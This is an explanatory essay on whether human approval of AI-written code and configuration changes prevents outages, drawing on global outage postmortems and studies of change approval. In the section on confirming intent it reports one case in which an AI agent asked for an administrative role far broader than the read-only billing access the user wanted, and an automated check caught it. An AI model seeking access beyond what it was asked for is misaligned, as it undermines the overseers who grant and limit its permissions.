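# Human approval of AI-proposed code and infrastructure changes: what global outages show

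## What a person approves, and the argument that approval is not enough

In software engineering, human approval is the rule that a change to a running service goes live only after a person has given recorded permission. A change is any edit to code, configuration, data or infrastructure that alters the service. The rule is much older than AI coding tools. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) dates formal code inspection to work by Michael Fagan in 1976. Fagan's procedure at IBM had six stages and could take up to three percent of a project's effort. According to Monperrus, most teams later adopted a lighter process in which one or two colleagues read a small set of edits on a screen, each in their own time. Many organisations now apply the approval rule to AI, which may write the code, settings or operating instructions, while a person accepts or refuses each proposal.

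Routine changes have brought down very large services. One caused Microsoft 365 to fail worldwide for about a day in November 2026, and Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked that outage to AI. If people who review human work miss faults like that, it is fair to ask how much the same review can catch in AI's work.

### One line of configuration

Suppose an online shop runs 400 gateway servers around the world that all use one database, and each server may keep up to 50 connections to it open at once. Pages load slowly in the evenings, so an engineer asks an AI agent (a language model that can read files and run commands by itself) to find out why. The agent finds requests waiting for a free connection and recommends raising the limit from 50 to 100 per server. This is an AI-proposed change, meaning that an AI system wrote it and a person may accept or refuse it.

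The agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits, with its discussion, that waits for review before joining the main code. The reviewer mostly looks at the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. Here, a line containing 50 is replaced by one containing 100. Automated tests start a single server with the new setting, connect it to a small test database and send it traffic, and all of them pass. The reviewer knows about the slow evenings, finds the reasoning sound and approves. This approval, or sign-off, is recorded permission to merge or deploy the change.

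The shop's configuration system then copies the new value to all 400 servers in 30 seconds. This is the propagation time, the time from the start of the deployment until the change is active everywhere it will go. During the evening peak, the servers begin to open more connections than the old limit allowed. The database accepts at most 25,000. The old limit allowed the servers 20,000 in total (400 × 50), but the new one allows 40,000 (400 × 100). The database refuses the excess, and customers in every country see errors. The diff shows neither the number of servers nor the database's limit. Both are part of the deployed state, which is the code, data, settings, load and dependencies running when a change arrives.

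Monitors raise an alarm four minutes after the first errors (the detection time). Engineers need another fifteen minutes to find which of the day's changes is at fault and restore the old value (the reversal time). Real reversals can take far longer. In the Azure outage of October 2025, Microsoft began to deploy its last known good configuration at 17:40 UTC and didn't declare the outage over until after midnight, CRN reported in *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*.

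The shop could have used a staged release, which sends a change to a small share of systems first and then to larger shares. Between steps, a health gate automatically checks live measurements and continues, stops or reverses the release. The aim is to reduce the blast radius, the share of users or systems that one faulty change can harm. In this example, the gate would catch the fault only after errors began. With *n* servers on the new limit, the most connections the servers can request is 20,000 + 50*n*, which passes 25,000 only when *n* exceeds 100. Stages of 1% and 10% would therefore look healthy. The next large step would bring errors, and because all the servers share the database, the errors could reach customers of servers that still had the old setting. The gate would still save most of the fifteen minutes, because the change to reverse would already be identified.

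The time of deployment also affects when a defect causes harm. If the shop had deployed at four in the morning, few servers would have needed their extra connections, so nothing would have gone wrong until evening or the next big sale. A latent fault is a defect that causes no visible harm when it goes live but leads to a failure later, when conditions change.

### Three acts that go by the name of approval

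The shop's reviewer approved a pull request, which is a decision about text. That decision usually comes hours or days after the request, and by itself it only lets the edit join the main code. But the shop had set its tools to deploy whatever joined the main code, so the approval also released the change, though nobody asked the reviewer about the timing of the release or how to undo it.

Other organisations separately ask a person for permission to deploy to production, the live systems that customers use. That person decides whether a particular version should go onto particular machines at that moment. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which deals with AI agents that operate networks and computer systems, describes a bundle of information that such a person ought to see. It contains the diff, the preconditions, the results of required checks, the plan for a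 staged release, the triggers and steps for reversal, and pointers to the evidence. A good bundle would have shown the shop's reviewer much more than a 50 and a 100, though the paper adds that the bundle does not by itself make the approval a good one.

A person who works alongside an AI agent also gives a much smaller kind of approval, to a single command the agent wants to run. The agent pauses until the person says yes or no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this runtime approval and found it in 15 production systems. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before it ran a command or modified a file, and this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company replaced these prompts with an automated check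 as the default on most of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

A finding about one of these acts often does not apply to another. According to Anthropic's own figures, users of Claude Code approved 97% of requests to run individual commands or take similar small steps, but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Most of the commands were probably harmless, which explains some of the gap. Still, a person who clicks through prompts may read a plan with care, and a study of either habit is weak evidence about how a colleague reads a pull request. One approval can also cover more than one act. If an agent holds credentials for the live systems, the person who accepts its command approves the edit and the deployment at once, and no second person has seen either.

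### The argument in four steps

The case against relying on approval alone runs as follows.

1. After approval, a change can spread faster than people can notice the harm and undo it.
2. The diff omits the deployed state with which the change interacts.
3. AI raises the number and size of changes, while the time people have for reviewing stays roughly fixed.
4. So approval alone gives AI-proposed changes no better protection than it gave human ones.

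Premise 1 compares propagation time with combined detection and reversal time, which in the shop are 30 seconds and 19 minutes. The word "can" matters because an organisation chooses how fast its changes spread. If a shop took two days over each release, the premise would be false for most faults, though not for latent ones, which may stay undetected for longer than any release takes.

The premise does not depend on AI. A person's working pace limits how often changes start, but not how fast each one spreads. If an engineer needs a day to write an edit and a colleague takes another day to get round to reading it, the team may start three changes a week, but each still reaches 400 servers in half a minute. An agent that starts thirty a week makes changes more frequent without altering how fast each one spreads. Outages from before AI coding tools are therefore relevant, and a slower author,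 human or machine, would reduce the number of faulty changes but not the reach of any one of them.

Premise 2 is true of the diff but not quite true of the reviewer, who may remember a fair part of the deployed state. The economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton analysed work records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, from January 2021 to August 2026. Reviewers already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, by the software architect Chris Woodruff (2026). Such a reviewer might have remembered the database's limit. Monperrus points out that an agent can read the full files, the tests, the edit history and the documentation, where a person reads only the diff, so an AI reviewer might have found the limit there. But those texts don't show tonight's load or which servers are out for maintenance, so premise 2 applies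 to any reviewer, human or machine, who works without live measurements.

The third premise is the weakest. Chen and Stratton's data support its first half: after firms adopted AI coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and lines of code by 44%. The data don't support its second half. The economists estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, roughly in step with the lines of code, while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. Bug reports per developer showed no significant change. Days before seeing these numbers, Woodruff had claimed in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026) that most teams respond to the extra code by approving it without reading it. Woodruff then withdrew the claim, but still has two doubts that seem reasonable: firms that pay for software to measure their engineers may be more disciplined than most, and the study has no data on outages.

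A narrower premise still holds. When more changes arrive than people can read, an organisation can let them wait, move people to reviewing, or read less carefully, and only the last of these weakens approval. Waiting is common. In the same data, time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, and *The Final Bottleneck* mentions one open-source project, OpenClaw, with more than 2,500 open pull requests. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, describes from inside a team that works with agents how the constraint on shipping software moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. This fits a finding Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that developers with AI tools write much more code without releasing a matching amount of new software. Moving people to reviewing has a limit, because few people know a given piece of code and a firm cannot hire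 others who already do. So the pressure to read less carefully is real, but how far people have given in to it has to be measured.

The conclusion that review does no better on AI changes than on human ones leaves open whether it does worse, and review can still be useful. If it stops half of all faults in human changes, stopping half of those in AI changes is also well worth doing. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to establish the conclusion for faults that depend on the deployed state. Premise 3 is needed only for the stronger claim that protection gets worse. Even without it, if the share of faulty changes and the share of those that reviewers miss both stay the same, 35.7% more changes means 35.7% more missed faults.

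One objection to this conclusion is that people check AI work harder. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a 2026 survey of 239 practitioners, gives this some support. Respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval from an AI-authored pull request when they remained uncertain, and that they put independent reasoning above passing tests. However, their technical reasons for stopping a review were much the same as for human work, and the survey relies on respondents' own accounts of what they do.

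### What the rival views recommend

Some proposals would strengthen human approval. *Agentic Code Review* (2026) calls review the most leveraged skill in software now, *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that at least one person other than the author approve agents' edits to deployment files, and Amazon has tightened its own review rules. Others would keep approval and add deployment controls, such as staged releases and automatic reversal, because a faulty change will sometimes get through however carefully people review it. Monperrus would hand most review to automated checks, because a person who reads plausible machine-written code gives only the appearance of assurance, and would reserve people for high-risk changes, novel designs and code for which the law requires a named human. Products are moving this way, including the pull-request review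 agents that Anthropic launched in November 2026, which Smith describes in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (2026). *The Final Bottleneck* argues that one has to throttle the flow of incoming changes when it exceeds capacity, and cites Pi, a project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers have no reason to trust.

These views address different premises, so they conflict less than they seem to. Slower flow and automated review both address premise 3, but neither would slow the rollout that took the shop's new limit to every server in 30 seconds. Controls on deployment don't shorten the reviewer's queue, but they address premise 1 directly. They also address premise 2 in part, because a staged release tests the change against the deployed state.

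### What approval does besides finding faults

Finding faults may never have been the main strength of code review. Monperrus, a critic of the practice, cites research at Microsoft which concluded that reviews there did not catch deep logic errors and were valuable mainly for spreading knowledge and keeping the code maintainable. A review that misses the database's limit can still serve those purposes.

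One purpose of human approval is to assign responsibility. Respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected people to keep reviewing AI-generated code partly because of legal exposure, and *The Final Bottleneck* holds that machines cannot carry responsibility. But assigning responsibility to approvers works only to the extent that they could have known better. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) leaves the final decision to merge with people, yet acknowledges that if a developer approves a change because of a confident but misleading AI security report, it becomes hard to say who is liable for the breach. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when a change arrives without its rationale, validation, context or owner. Monperrus replies that automated gates already block releases every day with no named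 person behind each verdict. That is true, but having a named person matters more when a gate lets a release through than when it blocks one.

Approval also confirms intent. The shop's reviewer could confirm that somebody wanted evenings to run faster and that the edit was an honest attempt to achieve this, neither of which a test of the code would establish. Automated checks can partly confirm intent when they can compare a change with the original request. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, the agent sought a role with full administrative control, and the check caught the mismatch.

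Finally, review by a second person stops anyone from making a change alone, whether maliciously or in haste. AI authorship makes it easy to bypass this safeguard by accident. If an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves the agent's pull request, the record lists an author and a reviewer, but only one person was involved. A rule against authors approving their own changes prevents this only if it counts the person who instructed the agent as an author.

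### What each kind of evidence can establish

A postmortem is an organisation's written account of an outage, its causes and its remedies. It can show that a particular change spread in seconds or that its fault lay outside the diff, which bears directly on premises 1 and 2. It cannot show how often approval fails, because faults that reviewers catch cause no outage and so have no postmortem. Studies of many approved changes can supply rates and comparisons, but disciplined teams tend to review more and break less, and the data rarely separate the effect of review from the effect of discipline.

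Incidents in which an AI system proposed the change can show that this kind of failure happens and how it unfolds. They are too few, and organisations disclose them too selectively, to show that AI changes fail more often than human ones. Review records show how long reviewers took and how often they approved, but a high approval rate is equally consistent with careless reading and with careful reading of mostly good work. Telling these apart requires an experiment in which researchers plant a fault and count how many reviewers notice it. The drawback is that participants usually work on code they do not own, for a service they are not on call for. Calculations can show what follows from a given propagation time or number of approvals, but other evidence is needed to show whether those numbers describe any real organisation.

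## Postmortems of human-made changes that caused worldwide outages

Outages that began with ordinary engineering work can be used to test the first two premises, about fast spread and what the diff omits. Five recent outages of this kind affected users worldwide, and the company responsible for each one published an account of it.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a new data file to Windows computers running its software, and the computers crashed. On 12 June 2025 Google Cloud began to reject requests from customers' software after a change to its quota policies, which limit how much each customer may use. Cloudflare, whose servers sit between websites and their visitors, had an outage on 18 November 2025 after it changed permissions on a database, and another on 5 December after it switched off an internal testing tool. On 12 November 2026 many Microsoft 365 users lost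 their email for most of a day because of a defect that had lain dormant for months.

The table uses the companies' own figures. "Not stated" means that the postmortem is silent.

| Outage | Propagation time | Detection time | Reversal time | Review and testing | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Under 78 min | Under 78 min | File withdrawn 78 min after release; about 99% of computers back online ten days later | Testing missed the mismatch | Older code, which new data exposed |
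| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Seconds | Within 2 min | Faulty check off everywhere 40 min after the start; last region recovered after about 2 h 40 min | Code released region by region; approval not stated | Code two weeks old, and blank fields in the new data |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Seconds for each generated file; the permission change was gradual | 3 min | About 3 h for most traffic; about 5 h 35 min for everything | Not stated | Older code, in two places |
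| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | About 1 min | 3 min | 22 min | Operating procedure followed; approval not stated | Older code |
| Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026 | Rollout began in July | Counted with reversal | 23 h 50 min from first harm | No harm seen for over three months | Latent fault, which load and reduced capacity exposed |

Google and Cloudflare don't state how long anyone took to approve the changes or what the approver saw, so their postmortems can't show whether reviewers were careless or, in Google's case, whether there was a reviewer at all. Google first attributed its outage to an invalid automated quota update, an analysis that TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* passed on to customers. In its full report, Google mentions a policy change but doesn't say who or what made it.

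Neither Google's list of remedies nor the one Cloudflare published after its November outage includes a new human approval step. Perhaps the engineers who knew these cases best doubted that closer review of the changes would have helped, though they may also have preferred remedies that don't slow everyone down.

### Fast spread, slow repair

CrowdStrike's sensor, the program that runs on each protected computer, uses small data files that specify what to look for. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the sensor expected 20 input fields and the new July file supplied 21. The sensor read memory beyond the end of its list, and the computer crashed. Earlier files for the same detection feature, from February 2024 onward, had worked in production. Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update*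 reports that the 21st field in the first of these files held a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, which helped hide the mismatch from developers and testers. Anyone who compared the July file with the earlier ones would have found a familiar format that had already worked.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet fetched the file, but those that crashed each time they started could not fetch a replacement, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Recovery time in this outage depended far more on the kind of damage than on how quickly the company withdrew the file.

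Google's outage resulted from two changes made two weeks apart. According to the incident report, reproduced in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers added a feature on 29 May to Service Control, the program that checks each incoming request against a customer's policies. They released it region by region. The faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present. No such policy was present during the rollout, so no problem appeared at any stage. On 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the system and reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, then restarted and crashed again.

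Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had shipped an off switch with the new feature, but it took them until about minute 25 to have the switch ready and until minute 40 to apply it everywhere. In the largest regions, the restarting programs all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it, so one region took about 2 hours 40 minutes to recover fully. Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began, because its status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed.

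Google's case supports premise 2 less than the other cases do. According to Google, the May code had no error handling for blank fields and no feature flag, a setting that would have turned the feature on gradually, starting with Google's internal projects. An attentive reviewer could have noticed either omission in the May diff. The blank fields might also have been visible in the June policy, if anyone reviewed it. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, where changes are tested before they go live.

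Cloudflare's December outage began with an urgent change to block attacks on a newly disclosed, serious vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). To inspect larger requests, engineers began raising in stages the amount of each request that servers hold in memory, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Since the tool had no effect on customer traffic, they turned it off using a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

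Turning it off meant applying a "killswitch" to a rule. Engineers followed the standard procedure for the killswitch, which they had used many times, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The program correctly skipped the rule, then failed when it looked for the results the rule would have produced. The bug had been in the code for many years. It affected only customers who were on Cloudflare's older proxy (the program that handles their traffic) and also used a particular set of Cloudflare's security rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic.

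An approver would have seen a request to turn off an unneeded internal tool using a well-tried method, and a sensible person would very likely have approved it. The engineers had used a gradual rollout for the change that clearly affected customers, but they deployed the other change, which did not seem to affect customers, everywhere at once.

These cases support the first premise, although engineers or monitors noticed trouble within about three minutes in the Google outage and both of Cloudflare's. Finding the cause and undoing the damage took much longer. In December, the revert reached every server about a minute after engineers issued it, so fast propagation also helped to end the outage.

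The speed was also partly a choice. At the time, Cloudflare already released software in stages, with automatic reversal if measurements showed a problem, but not configuration. In *Code Orange* (2025), its repair plan after the two outages, Cloudflare concedes that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

### Cloudflare's November outage, step by step

Cloudflare scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot (an automated visitor). A machine learning model computes the score from a list of features, which are traits of the request. Every five minutes, a program queries a database, builds a new list and sends it to every machine in the network so that the model can keep up with new attacks. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), written by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, recounts what happened when engineers changed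 permissions on that database.

1. The database keeps each table in two forms: one that users query, in a database called "default", and the underlying pieces, in a database called "r0". Users already had implicit access to the pieces. At 11:05 UTC engineers deployed a change that made this access explicit, as part of work to control more finely what each user's queries could do. From then on, a user who asked for a list of columns saw those in r0 as well.
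2. The program that builds the feature list asked for the columns of a table by name without specifying the database. Whoever wrote the query had assumed that only "default" would answer. Now r0 answered too, and the number of rows more than doubled.
3. The program put the duplicates into the feature file, which went out to all machines as usual.
4. The proxy sets memory aside in advance for at most 200 features, though it normally uses about 60. The new file had more than 200. In the newer version of the proxy, the code that checked the limit made no provision for an error, so the program stopped and visitors saw error pages.

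According to the timeline, the first customer errors occurred at 11:28. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the engineers then spent about two hours investigating other explanations. Cloudflare was rolling out the permissions gradually, and a query produced a bad file only if it ran on a part of the database that already had them. Good and bad files therefore alternated, and the network recovered and failed again, which looked like an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time. The engineers were not confident that the feature file was the trigger until 13:37. They stopped new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place worldwide by 14:30.

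A staged release limits the harm only if whatever the change produces also goes out in stages. Cloudflare staged the permission change but not the file that the change altered, so the fault reached the whole network anyway. The gradual rollout also made the cause harder to find.

### What a reviewer of the permission change could have seen

Prince does not show the diff, but judging by its stated purpose, it granted database users access they in effect already had. To predict the outage, a reviewer would have had to know that a query in the bot-detection system omitted the database name, that the query's output fed a file sent to the whole network at once, and that the proxy would stop if the file contained too many features. All of this was in Cloudflare's code, but there is no reason to think any of it was in the diff.

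A reviewer could have started on that path by asking which programs read the column lists that the change would lengthen. A search of the company's code might then have found the query. An AI reviewer of the kind Monperrus favours would have had an advantage over a busy colleague here, because it can read far more than the diff.

Even a reviewer who traced the whole chain could reasonably have approved the change, because doubling the usual 60 features gives 120, well below the limit of 200. Prince writes that the file doubled in size and that it contained more than 200 features, but does not explain how both can be true. The reliable way to find the problem was to run the query on a database with the new permissions and load the resulting file into a proxy. Prince does not say whether Cloudflare had such a test.

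A person also could not have usefully approved the file itself, because the system generated a new one every five minutes, or 288 a day. If anyone approved anything that morning, it was the permission change, and they did so before the defective file existed.

### Would better rules have turned the outages into rejected requests?

In 2026, after completing its repairs, Cloudflare announced mandatory coding rules that AI reviewers help to enforce. It claims that if it had enforced them earlier, both outages "would have been rejected merge requests instead of global incidents". (A merge request is the same as a pull request.) One rule forbids the command `.unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts. In the programming language Rust, this command takes the result of an operation and stops the program if the operation failed, which is how it stopped the proxy in November. A broader rule requires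 each service to check that the systems it depends on are in an expected state.

The reply is a good objection to a careless version of premise 2, because most older code was once in a diff. The `.unwrap()` that failed in November presumably was, and a reviewer who knew the rule could have rejected it without knowing about databases or permissions. The same is true of the missing error handling at Google. If each outage needs both a trigger and an older weakness, reviewers have two chances to prevent it, and the earlier one can be much better.

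However, Cloudflare's rule would have rejected only the request that introduced the proxy code. The permission change that immediately preceded the outage contained no forbidden command and could have passed. The rule therefore helps only if somebody applies it when the weak code is written or searches for that code later. Cloudflare now applies its rules to its entire codebase, but it says that a suspected breach leads to additional manual review, so a rejection still depends on a person agreeing with the automated reviewer.

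The rules also rely on knowledge gained from the outages. Before November, a reviewer who saw `.unwrap()` would have had to judge whether a file from Cloudflare's own systems could ever be malformed, and the natural answer was no. A fairer test of a rule is whether it would have prevented the next outage. If Cloudflare had banned `.unwrap()` on 19 November and removed every instance that week, the December outage would still have happened, because the faulty code was in another language, Lua, and looked up an object that did not exist. The broader rule might cover that case, but only if a reviewer counted an object inside the program's own rules module as a system the program depends on. According to Cloudflare's postmortem, a language with strict type checks would have prevented the error, and the replacement code in Rust did not have it.

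A programmer can obey the rule against `.unwrap()` and still handle the error badly. The older version of Cloudflare's proxy did not crash when it received the oversized file in November. It gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors. Cloudflare has since made its systems keep the last good file when they cannot read a new one, a design decision that banning a command would not have produced.

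Cloudflare's claim is therefore plausible for November, if the rule came with a sensible fallback, but doubtful for December. This suggests that explicit rules can stop an AI agent from adding a known kind of weakness, as they can stop a person. They offer much less protection against a harmless-looking edit that exposes a weakness someone else left years ago.

### Microsoft 365, where speed played no part

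In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) attributes its outage to a latent defect in Windows on the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, its email service. The defect was specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used and was absent from standard Windows. It made servers stop responding under heavier load. The outage therefore does not fit the pattern of a change that spreads faster than engineers can respond.

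In its preliminary report, Microsoft traced the defect to a gateway fix that it began to roll out in July. It saw no harm for more than three months afterwards, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026). On 12 November, North American use was at its peak while planned maintenance had reduced capacity and traffic from Teams (Microsoft's chat and meeting service) had shifted to the Exchange gateways. Microsoft says this combination was within normal operating limits and would not have caused disruption without the defect.

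The preliminary report put the loss of gateway capacity at 14%, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). At constant traffic, each remaining server would have had to carry about 16% more (1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16), and the Teams traffic and the daily peak added to that load. When servers stopped responding, the service automatically redistributed traffic, and the failure cascaded until more than 80% of the affected gateways were unresponsive.

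The outage reached 74 countries (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The impact lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, but Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until 04:15 on 14 November. Severity varied by region. One writer who covers Microsoft 365 began receiving email again after nearly 18 hours (Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*).

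Premise 1 does not apply here. Engineers had ample time to react, since over three months passed between the start of the rollout and the first harm, but they had nothing to react to until then. A health gate would have passed the July fix for the same reason. When a latent fault finally causes a failure, engineers lack their most useful clue, because the change at fault is no longer among the day's deployments.

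The outage strongly supports premise 2, in a form the shop example did not cover. In July no reviewer could have known which servers would be under maintenance on a particular evening in November. The people who planned the maintenance or moved the Teams traffic would also have had little reason to object, since each step was normal and so was the combination. Reviewers consider changes one at a time, and this failure required three conditions at once. A load test might have worked better, because the three conditions together were within normal limits and engineers could in principle have recreated them before release.

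### What postmortems leave out

Organisations write these postmortems about their own outages, and the details sometimes change. Prince blamed Cloudflare's November outage on a change to database permissions. A month later, in *Code Orange*, Cloudflare said the trigger was an automatic update to its bot classifier. It also gave the duration as about two hours and ten minutes, compared with about three hours in Prince's timeline. The trigger matters to the argument about approval because a person may well have approved the permission change, while the classifier update was automatic. Cloudflare also amended its December postmortem after publication to clarify the testing tool's role.

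Microsoft's account of its Outlook outage changed within a week. Its final report disclosed that some emails had never reached their recipients, along with failures it had not mentioned before, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Such changes need not be dishonest, since companies write their first accounts in haste and under pressure from customers. But companies also decide how far to investigate the causes. An investigator who stops at a missing error check will recommend a coding rule. One who also asks who approved the permission change, and with what information, might recommend something else. Neither Cloudflare nor Google published an answer to that question.

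Without postmortems for the faults that reviewers catch, the public record can hide very large differences in how well review works. Suppose two companies each have one large outage a year from a change that a person approved. At the first, engineers propose 100 seriously faulty changes a year and reviewers stop 99. At the second, engineers propose one and the reviewer misses it. Both companies have the same public record of one outage and one postmortem.

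Looking only at worldwide outages also favours certain kinds of failure. If a staged release halts after reaching 1% of servers, few outsiders notice, and the company has little reason to publish anything. A faulty change usually harms users everywhere only if it spreads quickly or its harm stays hidden until the rollout is over. Those are the two patterns in the table. Four of its five changes spread quickly, but this doesn't show how common that is among all changes. Cloudflare's deployment process for just one system, which runs customers' own programs, started more than 50 times in one week of 2026. There is ordinarily no public record of such a week, whether reviewers caught several serious faults beforehand or there were none to catch.

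## Studies of many approved changes: how often approval stops failure

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial firms, analysed more than a million changes that a sample of those firms made to live systems in 2019. Only 1.6% caused an incident, according to *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), the law firm HSF Kramer's summary of the FCA report *Implementing Technology Change*. Postmortems can't provide a rate like this. People, or scripts they had written, made practically all such changes in 2019.

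A low rate can still mean many failures. The firms had 13,767 incidents from changes, and 14% of these affected customers. (That total is 1.6% of about 860,000 changes, so the FCA may have calculated the rate from only part of its sample.) The average firm made 35,000 changes that year, according to The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change*. At a rate of 1.6%, that is 560 incidents, or about three every two days.

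A later study suggests that the rate for serious incidents can be higher. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) examined 175,000 changes at the Dutch bank ING from November 2022 to October 2023. A product owner at ING must approve every change before release. About 2.4% of the changes led to an incident in the top two of the bank's five priority levels. The researchers linked a change to an incident only if staff had named it as the cause in the incident's record, so they may have missed some changes that caused incidents.

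Smaller faults get past reviewers more often. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 12.2% of roughly 97,000 pull requests merged into the Firefox browser between May 2019 and January 2025 introduced new bugs despite tests and code review. Most bugs never cause an outage, so this rate isn't comparable with the banks' figures.

Changes also cause only some outages. They accounted for a quarter of high-severity incidents in the FCA's review, so even perfect approval would not have prevented most of those incidents at the British firms. For Google, Kapel and colleagues cite roughly 70% of outages.

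These rates cover only the faulty changes that approvers let through, not those they turned away.

### What a 90% approval rate can mean

Some firms the FCA studied used change advisory boards, committees that assess proposed changes before deployment. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed in 2019, and at some firms the board had not rejected any. The FCA questioned whether such boards were always effective.

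Suppose engineers propose 100 major changes and a board approves 90. Major changes were about twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident, so assume that 3% of the approved changes cause one, for a total of 2.7 incidents. If all ten rejected changes would have caused incidents, the board prevented 10 out of 12.7, or 79%. If the rejected changes were only as risky as the approved ones, it prevented 0.3 out of 3, or 10%, the same share it would have prevented on average by rejecting ten changes at random. The FCA's figure is consistent with both results.

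A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. If 3% of proposed changes are faulty, a board with perfect judgement approves 97%. Never rejecting anything is stronger evidence, but only if the board reviews enough changes. At the same 3% fault rate, the chance that a year's changes include no faulty ones is 40% for a board that reviews 30 major changes (0.97³⁰) and about 1 in 9,000 for one that reviews 300.

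Approval rates also leave out the effects a review has before the final decision. An engineer who expects a board review may test the change again or drop it. The board may ask for a better rollback plan before approving the change, and a record of final decisions would show only the approval. A team that knows the board approves everything may skip this preparation and have more incidents at the same approval rate.

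The ING study offers some evidence that approvers could do better. Kapel and colleagues trained models to predict, before deployment, which changes would cause incidents. Their best model outperformed the rule-based risk score the bank already used to support its decisions. The most influential inputs included the written description of the change and information about the team making it. But the researchers didn't compare the model with the approvers, who may already have known which teams to worry about.

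### Approval by a board and approval by a colleague

The best-known evidence against formal approval comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme, now part of Google, that surveys people who build and run software. Its *State of DevOps 2019*, by Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, draws on six years of work and responses from over 31,000 professionals. It sorts teams into low, medium, high and elite performers at delivering software, using cluster analysis, which groups similar cases statistically. It then compares a formal process, in which an outside board or senior manager approves significant changes, with a light process that everyone understands.

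Respondents whose organisations had the formal process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval went with a lower change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a failure in production. (One sentence in the report has heavy approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures. It contradicts the report's conclusion and is probably a slip.)

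DORA's measure of performance includes speed, and waiting for a board takes time, so a team can become a low performer without breaking anything more often. The figure of 2.6 is therefore weaker evidence against approval than it looks. The finding on failure rates matters more to the argument about approval.

That finding doesn't show that boards are useless, because firms with riskier systems may be more likely to have them. Suppose 10% of a bank's changes would fail without a board, and its board cuts this to 5%. A company with a simple website has no board, and 5% of its changes fail too. A survey of the two would find no link between boards and failure, even though the bank's board halved its failure rate.

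A firm may also have set up a change advisory board because its changes were failing. *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a post by Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, says that firms sometimes create boards after a series of failed deployments. DORA also says that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. If so, boards would be more common at firms that already had high failure rates, and a survey taken at one moment would make boards look worse than they are.

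The book *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Gene Kim, went further, concluding from earlier DORA surveys that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the passage as proof that boards are ineffective. The surveys can't support so strong a claim. In them, external approval was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery, but not correlated with the failure rate. That lack of correlation could hide a real benefit or harm.

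DORA proposes a way approval could cause failures. If each release needs several signatures, teams release less often and put more into each release. A large release has more places for a fault, and engineers have more to search through when it fails. The 2019 data supported this, and the FCA also found that frequent releases went with fewer incidents. The mechanism is plausible, but firms that release often may also have newer systems and better tests.

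The FCA did find that firms with longer-established arrangements for governing change had higher success rates, though possibly because well-run firms keep their procedures for longer. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a similar split in the consultancy's own research. Sending every change to a board did not correlate with the failure rate, while effective change management correlated strongly with availability. A firm can have good procedures without sending every change to a board.

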